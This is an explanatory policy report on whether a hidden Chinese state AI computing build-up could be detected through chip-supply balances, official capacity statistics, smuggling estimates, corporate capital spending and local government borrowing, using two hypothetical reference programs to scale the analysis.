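# Could a hidden Chinese data center build-up be detected from public financial and construction data?

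## What a hidden build-up would consist of and what is already known

AI data centers are large buildings full of specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. China has more of this capacity than any country except the United States, and most of it was built openly. Ministries publish targets, companies sign contracts with landlords, and provinces compete for the projects. In a hidden build-up, the Chinese state would assemble AI computing capacity for its own use and hide this from the public. A "state compute program" is any AI computing capacity built or reserved for a government and its military, regardless of who formally owns the buildings.

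A hidden build-up would still need chips, money, land and electricity, which all leave traces in public sources such as company accounts, stock prices, local construction filings and commercial satellite images. How visible these traces are depends mostly on the size of the build-up and how much ordinary construction surrounds it.

Analysts of US-China competition ask about a hidden build-up because they want to know how much computing power the Chinese state can command. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, describes China's whole data center build-up as a state-directed campaign that involves military-civil fusion, the policy of moving technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Washington cannot judge whether to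 tighten export controls on chips without a concrete sense of what China already has and needs.

People who design international AI agreements have a different reason to look for hidden data centers. Most such agreements would work by controlling chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides that job into preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips out of unmonitored buildings, and finding chips that are already hidden. It concludes that the search for hidden chips is the first of the three to fail as violations require less computing, and that without this search, inspectors would monitor only what a government chose to show them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls the undeclared facilities "dark compute".

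### What an AI data center contains

The basic unit is the AI chip, usually a graphics processor or a relative of one. Manufacturers mount several chips in a server, together with ordinary processors, memory and network links, and operators stack the servers in racks. A current Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall and holds 72 chips. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, where a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.)

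That density makes the buildings recognisable. The heat is too great for equipment inside the walls to remove, so rows of cooling units with large fans stand on the roof or around the building. Diesel generators line the sides in case the grid fails, and a nearby substation lowers the voltage. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats the combination of these three features as the mark of an AI data center, but warns that Chinese substations are often inside a plain rectangular building with only the cables showing.

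Two units recur in everything that follows. IT power is the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other losses. The whole facility needs 20 to 50% more, by Epoch AI's reckoning, and average consumption typically runs at 60 to 80% of capacity. The other unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any mixture of chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. Epoch AI adds up the theoretical peak speed of the chips in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format common in AI training, and divides by the speed of one H100:

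H100e = total 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A peak rating is a ceiling on what a site can do. It takes no account of idle chips or slow connections between them.

### Two programs of fixed size

A campus at Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, provides a sense of scale for the rest of the discussion. The landlord, VNET, began clearing land in March 2024. The first building went into operation in July 2025 and the fourth in December 2025. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus has since held 123,000 H100e on 221 megawatts (MW) of IT power, at a capital cost of $8.4 billion. It projects 388,000 H100e, 700 MW and a capital cost of $26.5 billion for the third quarter of 2027.

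The current figures work out to about 1.8 kilowatts and $68,000 per H100e. At that rate, a program of 100,000 H100e would need 180 MW and $6.8 billion, and a program ten times as large would need 1.8 gigawatts (GW) and $68 billion. Rounded versions of these figures define the small and large hypothetical reference programs.

| | VNET Bayin Ulanqab, since December 2025 | Small reference program | Large reference program |
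|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 123,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
| IT power | 221 MW | about 200 MW | about 2 GW |
| Capital cost | $8.4 billion | about $7 billion | about $70 billion |

So the small program is slightly smaller than Ulanqab, and the large one is eight times Ulanqab's size. If built at a single site, the large program would rival Colossus 2 in Memphis, which, at 1.1 million H100e, is the largest AI data center by computing power that Epoch AI has catalogued.

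The power figures are uncertain. Epoch AI infers IT power at Ulanqab mainly from the cooling equipment, and gives any such estimate an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The choice of chip makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI thinks that Ulanqab runs on Huawei's Ascend 910C, and its *Huawei Horinger* gives a similar figure of 2.1 kilowatts per H100e for Huawei's own campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. Colossus 2 uses 946 MW, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. With chips that efficient, the large program would need about 850 MW instead of 2 GW. Epoch AI has gathered evidence of Nvidia chip smuggling from indictments and press investigations. A state that obtained smuggled chips would have fewer power lines and less cooling equipment to hide.

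The costs are even less certain, because Epoch AI does not observe what VNET or its customers paid. It multiplies IT power by a flat $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The $8.4 billion is therefore calculated from the 221 MW, and the two figures are not independent evidence. On the same split, about $48 billion of the large program's $70 billion would go on servers and networks, and only about $22 billion on anything a construction record might contain.

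### What "hidden" can mean

A state can hide a data center's site, its purpose or its user. People who worry about secret data centers usually picture a hidden site, such as a building in a remote valley or under a mountain. A state can also build openly and give a false purpose, so that a military facility appears in the records as a factory or a regional cloud center. Or it can leave both the site and the purpose public and conceal only the user, so that a company publicly owns an AI data center but a ministry uses the chips.

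The user of a data center is the easiest thing to conceal, because commercial secrecy usually hides it already. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes can't establish who uses it. Ulanqab is one of the best-documented AI sites in China, and nobody has any known reason to deceive observers about it. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the owner and user of the chips there, but marks both entries "speculative".

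Detection also has three levels, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The first is noticing that something is missing from the totals, for instance that China has acquired more chips than all known buildings and uses can account for. This unexplained remainder, called the residual, sets an upper limit on what could be hidden but does not show where it is. The second level is finding the site, and the third is establishing what it is for. A satellite image can show where a building is without showing who uses it.

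The first two kinds of work could detect an unknown site, since its chips and electricity are missing from someone's records and its roof is visible to satellites. A secret user inside the known fleet, meaning the data centers whose existence and location are already public, would not change any totals. Its chips, money and power have an innocent commercial explanation, so only evidence about their purpose would help detect the secret user.

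### The open build-up

In February 2022 the Chinese government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, a plan to move computing from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheap land, cool air and plentiful renewable power. The plan has eight regional hubs and ten data center clusters, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Four of the hubs cover the big urban regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu-Chongqing, and the others are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. By June 2024 direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that the hubs now hold more than 80% of the country's official AI computing capacity.

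A secret site would attract the least attention inside a hub, among dozens of similar buildings. But construction has also spread beyond the hubs. Hanso notes that the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation with paramilitary roots, runs 37 data centers in Xinjiang, which the original plan did not mention, and has ten more under construction there.

Chinese data centers have several kinds of owner. State telecom carriers hold about a third of national capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an article from the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis. ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth and rents nearly all of it. Its landlords include VNET and GDS, which are both listed in the United States, but together they won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba have placed since 2024. Several of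 the largest landlords have never been listed anywhere, and ByteDance is private. State banks also build data centers for their own use. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* found state banks clustered with the telecom carriers at Horinger, while Ulanqab drew more private investment.

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that local governments in more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centers, and that Beijing encourages them to build somewhat ahead of demand. Some have built far ahead of it. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found only 34 to 41% of racks in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. This spare capacity would make a secret program harder to detect, because a half-empty data center in Gansu is normal and a state that wanted space quickly could fill existing buildings without starting new construction.

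SemiAnalysis counted China's data centers building by building and in September 2026 reported more than 1,000 facilities, over 60 operators and over 24 GW of capacity. That excludes about 20 GW of projects with delivery dates and another 30 GW of announcements. It also noted that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Counts of buildings differ too. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives 449 data centers at the end of 2023, while Hanso gives 633 "hyperscale and large" ones for the same year. Much of the difference is probably because authors draw the line between a data center and a server room in different places.

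The small reference program would be less than 1% of a 24 GW fleet, and the large one about 8%. Everlyn and colleagues write that an operator in China routinely finishes a 100 MW facility in under twelve months, so the small program amounts to two or three ordinary buildings and a year's work. An outsider could not detect it from national capacity totals alone. The large program might be detectable with a good building-level count, but is unlikely to be detectable using estimates that differ by a factor of fifteen.

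### The official computing figure

The government publishes its own total, measured in computing speed. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, said on 21 April 2026 that China's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

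A South China Morning Post article, reprinted in The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), found that the ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops was more than 6,000 times larger than the Chinese entries in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The article raised the possibility of a "dark pool" of computing, although a vice minister had announced the figure at a press conference. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the two sources measure. The Top500 ranks individual machines that their owners volunteer, and tests them in 64-bit arithmetic. The ministry's figure is a national total in 16-bit arithmetic, as the World Internet Conference (2026) specified, and chips can do far more 16-bit calculations per second. The article acknowledges that the total would be only 120 to 230 exaflops on the stricter standard. That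 is still hundreds of times the Top500 entries, but commercial AI clusters that nobody submits to the ranking could account for the difference.

The Chinese statistics also mix units, which makes them hard to compare. Hanso reports a national goal of 300 exaflops for 2025 in 32-bit arithmetic, next to regional figures in 16-bit. Strider and SCSP give the 2025 goal for AI computing as 105 exaflops, while Tao puts the country's capacity at 788 exaflops (16-bit) by June of that year. Because the units may differ, the last two figures don't show that China exceeded its goal sevenfold.

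An H100 does about half as many operations per second in 16-bit as in 8-bit, so the official figure of 1,882 exaflops corresponds to some 1.9 million H100e. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the total had risen to 2,592 exaflops by the end of September, up 146% in a year. That is about 2.6 million H100e, if the ministry adds up standard peak ratings and counts each chip once. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate of about 2.8 million is close to this figure and to a separate count that its author had not seen, though the author warns that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. An estimate that starts from visible demand would also leave out a secret military user.

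Between March and September 2026, the official total grew by the equivalent of about 120,000 H100e a month. The small reference program equals less than a month of that growth. The large one equals more than eight months of it, or 38% of the ministry's September total, so it would be very hard to hide within rounding error. Both programs would become harder for outsiders to detect over time, because the ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops, as TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reported. Even the large program would be only a tenth of that total.

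None of this shows whether the ministry's total would include a secret program. The government certainly sees more than it publishes, since it releases the total but not a list of what the total includes. CGTN reported in April that a national monitoring platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops (1,370 exaflops) of the 1,880 exaflops then in existence. The rest, roughly 500,000 H100e, may belong to operators who had not joined yet. In September the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

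### Evidence for a secret program so far

Public evidence that a hidden program already exists is thin and indirect. Nobody appears to have published the location of a hidden Chinese AI data center or identified a gap in the totals that only a hidden program could explain.

The Chinese state's use of data centers is well documented. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that works from public records, describes how data centers process the biometric and behavioral data used for mass surveillance in the Uyghur region. This shows that the state does sensitive work in data centers and that investigators can sometimes establish a data center's purpose from open sources. It is not evidence of a large secret AI program, and neither is the military complex under construction outside Beijing that press reports call Beijing Military City. Outsiders can see the complex but can only guess what computing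 it will hold.

Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500 list of supercomputers, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines as tensions with the United States rose. Some fast Chinese computers are therefore probably missing from the public rankings. These are supercomputers, though, and their owners may be withholding them more out of fear of sanctions than to hide an AI build-up.

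The remaining argument, from Koopmanschap and Barten, is that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner, so some could be in hidden facilities. They think a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but that nobody can rule out a hidden one with full confidence. The number of unattributed chips mostly reflects how little the people counting them could find out, and many of the chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has traced.

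## How many AI chips could be unaccounted for

Four estimates determine the residual for AI chips:

residual = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips − known deployments

Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar estimate for the whole world, starting from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to specific companies. It assigns 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million. They take about a million chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

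The "chips" in this count are probably H100 equivalents (H100e), because Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at about 20 million in that unit. The 1.12 million Chinese chips are not missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the category covers chips evidently sold to Chinese companies and excludes smuggled ones. The count also stops around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months.

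### Chips made in China

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, and outsiders have to estimate its sales. Epoch AI collected estimates for 2025 that range from 200,000 Ascend chips (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (SemiAnalysis), though the low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI's own estimate for 2025 is about 600,000 of the newer 910C and 200,000 of the older 910B. Adding its figures for 2024 gives 650,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of 2025, or about 710,000 H100e. Its 90% interval for 2025 alone is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, and the 170,000 H100e between those two figures is more than the entire small reference program.

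One way to estimate production is to start from the factory. An analyst estimates how many silicon wafers a plant processes, how many dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) fit on each wafer, and what share of the dies work. That share, the yield, falls exponentially with the size of the die:

working dies per wafer ≈ (wafer area ÷ die area) × e^(−defects per cm² × die area)

The 910C uses two dies of about 6.65 cm² each. If a plant had 0.1 defects per cm², 51% of these dies would work, and at 0.2 only 26% would. Chinese plants don't publish their defect rates, so an outsider who counted the wafers correctly could still easily be wrong about output by a factor of two.

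Memory gives a better check. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which few companies can make, and Epoch AI considers it the main limit on Huawei's production. Its estimate for 2026 adds up the sources of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary, slower memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old Samsung stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
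| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e, matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report. The small reference program would take about six weeks of that output. The large one would take more than the whole year's output, so Huawei could supply it only over several years or by selling fewer chips to its commercial customers.

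The figures are much firmer for Cambricon, a smaller chip designer listed in Shanghai. Its annual report gives its 2025 unit sales. Epoch AI excluded the cheap embedded chips and estimated that Cambricon sold about 110,000 AI chips. These come to only 29,000 H100e, so Cambricon hardly affects the balance, even though it is the best-documented producer.

### Legal imports

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each share by an estimated price per chip to estimate how many were sold. The method is fairly accurate. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, and Epoch AI's model estimated 2.54 million, about 15% fewer.

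China's main legal AI chip import in 2024 and early 2025 was the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, equivalent to some 220,000 H100e, before the US restricted the chip in April 2025. These H20s and the chips from Huawei and Cambricon account for all but about 150,000 of the 1.12 million H100e in the Chinese category. Most of the rest are presumably A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold to China until October 2023.

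Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had since overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power. This makes the balance less reliable, because Nvidia, which publishes audited accounts, now supplies a smaller share of the chips.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the most uncertain part of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reached this figure by combining two estimates.

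Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 530,000 H100e have been diverted to China. It starts from the almost 300,000 H100e that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or are missing. Epoch AI adjusts this figure down for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up for undetected cases. It guesses that authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate is eight times higher if they detect 10% than if they detect 80%.

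The other estimate starts from the Chinese gray market, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the volume each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, for a total of about 700,000 H100e. Reporters can find vendors because vendors have to find customers, but a state program that imported chips through its own front companies would be much harder to notice this way.

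CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and thought that anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. Epoch AI compares this estimate with a later one from ChinaTalk and with its own, all in H100e:

| H100e smuggled (90% interval) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
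| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Total through 2025 | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model for its gray-market estimate.

Customs records offer a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $18,000 per H100e, the value in the largest US smuggling indictment, the $3.2 billion gap would equal around 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since importing countries often record where goods were made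 and exporting countries record the next stop. The method also depends on Chinese customs officers recording the servers honestly. They have little reason to misreport a private company's purchases, but a government could keep its own purchases out of the statistics.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a C4ADS report, looked for individual transactions in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. She identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China:

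- Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into larger contracts, and most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry.
- Traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
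- Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, has opaque owners who may have ties to China.

The first two routes add up to $15 million. The small reference program would spend over $4 billion on servers and networks, hundreds of times the amount in these records. Kondi says her findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The records are more useful for identifying who buys the chips, because even buyers close to the military leave some procurement records.

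Megaspeed is the best real example of a residual. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia cataloged only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly recent models, with the combined computing power of around 111,000 H100e, slightly more than the small reference program. Nobody has shown publicly where they are, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having gone to China. Outsiders can therefore notice a gap the size of the small program when they can compare one company's import records with a physical count, but no outsider has a physical count for China as a whole.

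Single seizures are tiny by comparison. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers falsely declared as electrical components. At $18,000 per H100e, supplying the small program would take almost 150 such shipments.

### Subtracting what is known

How many chips are unaccounted for depends heavily on what counts as a known deployment. The strictest test counts only chips in buildings that someone has located. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers just 15% of the world's advanced chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the count of verified Chinese systems as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China publishes so little. This test leaves most Chinese chips unaccounted for, but only because nobody has matched them to a building.

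The Chinese government's total gives a much smaller residual. The ministry's figures imply about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025 and 1,882 in March 2026. Halfway between them, at the end of 2025, the total would have been around 1,470 exaflops, or 1.5 million H100e. China made or legally imported 1.12 million H100e and smugglers brought in 660,000, for a total supply of 1.78 million. The residual is about 300,000 H100e.

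That result depends heavily on the estimates used. With Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling, the residual falls slightly below zero, which is impossible, and with the high estimate it rises to more than 1.2 million. The choice of official figure also matters. Tao quotes a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025, which would raise the central residual to over 700,000. The ministry's figure may also include chips from before 2022, which Epoch AI mostly leaves out, and it may already include chips in a secret program.

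A third approach is to estimate China's supply of AI computing and subtract what Chinese companies need. ChinaTalk added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computing, and estimated supply at about 2.7 million H100e. It separately estimated demand at about 2.8 million. The difference is a shortfall of about 100,000 H100e, which is as large as the small reference program, but unaccounted-for chips would appear as a surplus.

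This happens because the errors in two large totals don't shrink when one is subtracted from the other. If the errors are independent, the margins combine as follows:

margin of residual = √(margin of supply² + margin of known use²)

If both of ChinaTalk's totals are accurate to within 20%, their margins of error are 540,000 and 560,000 H100e, and the residual's margin is about 780,000. The large program would barely exceed that margin. Both totals would have to be accurate to within about 2.6% for the small program to be detectable, and no estimate of Chinese computing is nearly that accurate.

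The errors may also be correlated. An analyst who overrates the Ascend chip will overstate both the supply and the computing power of the data centers that use it, and these errors partly cancel. A mistake about smuggling affects only the supply, so the residual is off by the full amount.

More data will help only if the sources measure the same thing. Tao cites an older Epoch AI estimate that China holds roughly 15% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* now reports, based on customs and production records, that about 10% of the computing sold since 2022 ended up in China. On a stock of 20 million H100e, the five-point difference is 1 million H100e, which is the size of the entire large program.

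### How much of the residual each program would take

| Possible residual | H100e | Small program's share | Large program's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips worldwide without a named owner | 4.5 million | 2% | 22% |
| Upper limit from Koopmanschap and Barten | 1 million | 10% | 100% |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 15% | 152% |
| Chinese supply minus the ministry's total | 300,000 | 33% | 333% |
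| The same, with the high estimate of smuggling | 1.2 million | 8% | 83% |

The small program fits within each of these residuals, so counting chips cannot rule it out. The large program would fit only if smuggling were near the top of the estimated range and most of the unexplained chips had gone to a single buyer, or if the ministry's total already included the program.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* forecasts how much AI computing China could hide under a future deal with the United States. In its scenario, which is presented mainly as a recommendation, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The forecast assumes that China starts a competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal and that the United States competently carries out the proposed policies. Under those conditions, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4% of the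 world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for later detection.

This number is a modeled judgment, and the team says its members had different intuitions about it. It is large mainly because the world has about 200 million H100e by early 2029 in the scenario. The same percentages of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count would be only 20,000 to 280,000 H100e, enough for the small program but not the large one. The percentages may be too low for present conditions. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is already about 3% of the world's stock, because export controls are looser than the scenario assumes. But those chips went to many buyers, and much of the trade became known.

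### Chips that the balance would miss

A secret chip factory would add to the supply without appearing in any estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today for advanced AI chips, because the plants are too large and complex to build covertly. Extra production at a known plant is more plausible. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, devoted a fairly small share of its capacity to Ascend dies because phone processors were better business, and warns that this could change quickly. Scarce HBM would limit how many of the extra dies could be used, but the Ascend 950PR doesn't need HBM. About 200,000 of those chips would supply the small program.

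Chips made from stockpiled dies could also be unaccounted for. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls. The chips that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 would have required about 2 million dies, at one per 910B and two per 910C. That would leave at least 900,000, minus any lost in assembly. With enough memory, Huawei could turn them into 450,000 910Cs, or roughly 350,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile in ordinary production during 2026, but an outsider could not easily tell if some of it went elsewhere.

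The balance also can't detect chips that a company buys openly and later hands over to the state. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, but not where they are or who uses them. Its Nvidia figures are based on deliveries to the first customer, often a server manufacturer. An older SemiAnalysis article argued that China already had enough chips for the world's largest training cluster, but that they were scattered among many owners. If the government gathered some of them in one place, the national total would stay the same.

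Chinese users can also rent computing abroad. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Such use is generally legal, and nobody publishes the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million Nvidia H100 chips. A secret military program would probably avoid machines that a foreign company could inspect or switch off. But if Chinese companies moved their work abroad, that would free chips at home for the state.

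## Whether the spending would show in accounts and budgets

Outsiders can look for payments for a hidden program in the accounts and budgets of companies, local governments and the military. They can also look for the income in the accounts of the companies that make servers, cooling equipment, transformers and optical parts. If each reference program took two years to build, the small one would cost about $3.5 billion a year and the large one about $35 billion.

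Those estimates may overstate costs in China. They use Epoch AI's flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, but Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that Chinese data centers generally cost less than American ones because of local incentives and cheaper labor, components and construction. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a 5 billion yuan ($735 million) data center in Jiashan, a county bordering Shanghai, that will have a capacity of 15,000 petaflops in its first phase and 30,000 when finished. If these are 16-bit petaflops and the 5 billion yuan covers everything, the site will cost about $24,000 per H100e, roughly a third of the estimate for Ulanqab. At that price, the small program would need only $2.4 billion. But local announcements don't always include the cost of servers, so the Jiashan figure could easily be too low.

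### Capital spending by companies

Listed companies publish their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capex, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Everlyn and colleagues. For the first time on record, all three had negative free cash flow, meaning their operations brought in less cash than they invested.

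At that rate the three companies would spend $80 billion a year. The small program would add 4% to this and the large one 44%. Even the larger increase might not stand out, because it would be less than $9 billion a quarter, and the companies' real spending had just risen by more than $10 billion a quarter. Commercial demand for AI was enough to explain that rise. If one of the companies had bought some of the servers for a ministry, its capex would have included the money without revealing the purpose, and auditors who confirmed that the company owned the servers would not have checked what they computed.

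Some of the equipment is also outside China. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese internet companies to double the data center capacity they lease abroad between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW. An outsider comparing capex with known Chinese sites would first have to estimate how much of it went into these foreign buildings.

ByteDance is a bigger problem, because it spends more than any of the three and publishes no such accounts. It also rents nearly all of its space, which splits the cost of a data center between two companies' accounts. The landlord pays for the building and the power equipment, and the tenant pays for the servers. Under Epoch AI's cost split, the landlord's share of the small program would be about $2.2 billion and the tenant's about $4.8 billion. If the tenant were unlisted, less than a third of the total would appear in public accounts if the landlord were listed, and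 none if it were not.

Renting also spreads the cost over time. A ministry that rented the finished small program for five years would pay roughly $1.4 billion a year, plus interest, electricity and the owner's profit. Its payments would look like those for an ordinary cloud services contract.

Large state groups could hide even more spending. The telecom carriers have listed subsidiaries that publish capex, but their parent companies also invest and disclose much less. Everlyn and colleagues report that the grid companies plan to spend over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, or about $150 billion a year. Even if a grid company paid for everything in the small program except the servers and networks, the extra $1.1 billion a year would be less than 1% of that plan. The same part of the large program would be about 7%, which might be noticeable if the grid companies published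 a full list of projects.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. Its unnamed sources said the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, was drafting the plan with other agencies. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centers, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. Discussions of the plan were still at an early stage.

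The state would raise most of the money by issuing government bonds, including some with terms of more than ten years, and by drawing on state funds for strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would cover the rest. The 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and adding the power grid could bring the total to at least 5 trillion.

*China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, disputes that the $295 billion figure was new. When three government agencies issued guidelines for national data infrastructure in January 2025, officials projected that the build-out would drive about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. The firm also considers the amount small, at about $60 billion a year compared with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were set to invest in 2026.

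The two accounts may describe different things. Officials in 2025 forecast the total investment that would follow from their policy, whereas Bloomberg's sources described a plan that the state would mostly finance itself. This difference matters more for detection than the figure's age, because an outsider could compare a budget with the projects it funded and look for missing money, but a forecast has no list of payments behind it. Even if the plan is a budget, bond investors would learn how much the state had borrowed, but not necessarily which buildings it had paid for.

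The small program would take a little over 2% of the plan's 2 trillion yuan, and the large one would take 24%. A state telecom carrier could build the small program as one of its many sites under the plan, with an ordinary description and financing. The large program would use so much of the money that outsiders might notice how little computing the rest of the plan delivered, although they would first have to rule out waste and delay as the cause.

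Spending through state investment funds is also hard to trace. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that the third phase of China's main chip fund began in May 2024 with $47.5 billion, two-thirds of the large program's cost. A fund's size is public, but once the fund has bought shares in a company, outsiders depend on that company's accounts to see where the money went.

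### Borrowing by local governments

Local governments pay for much of China's infrastructure, and they announce data centers with bigger budgets than the small program's. Chen reports that Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong province, plans to have a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island by 2030, at twice the cost of the small program. Such plans often shrink or stall, so outsiders can't assume the announced sum was spent, and a project that received less than its announced budget would not be suspicious.

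Much of the borrowing goes through local government financing vehicles, companies that a city or province owns and uses to borrow outside its official budget. When a vehicle sells bonds to the public, it has to publish a prospectus and accounts. It can also borrow from banks, which reveals much less. A vehicle might own an industrial park, roads and a data center, and report a single figure for construction in progress across all of them.

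Guizhou, one of the eight computing hubs, shows how hard it would be to pick out a secret project this way. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) attributes the province's heavy debts to massive spending on infrastructure and to incentives for data center builders. In 2024 Guizhou ranked 30th, near the bottom, among Chinese provinces for its ratio of debt to revenue. Debt that data centers don't pay back is therefore normal there. But a province in this position would struggle to finance the large program by itself, so the money would probably have to come from Beijing.

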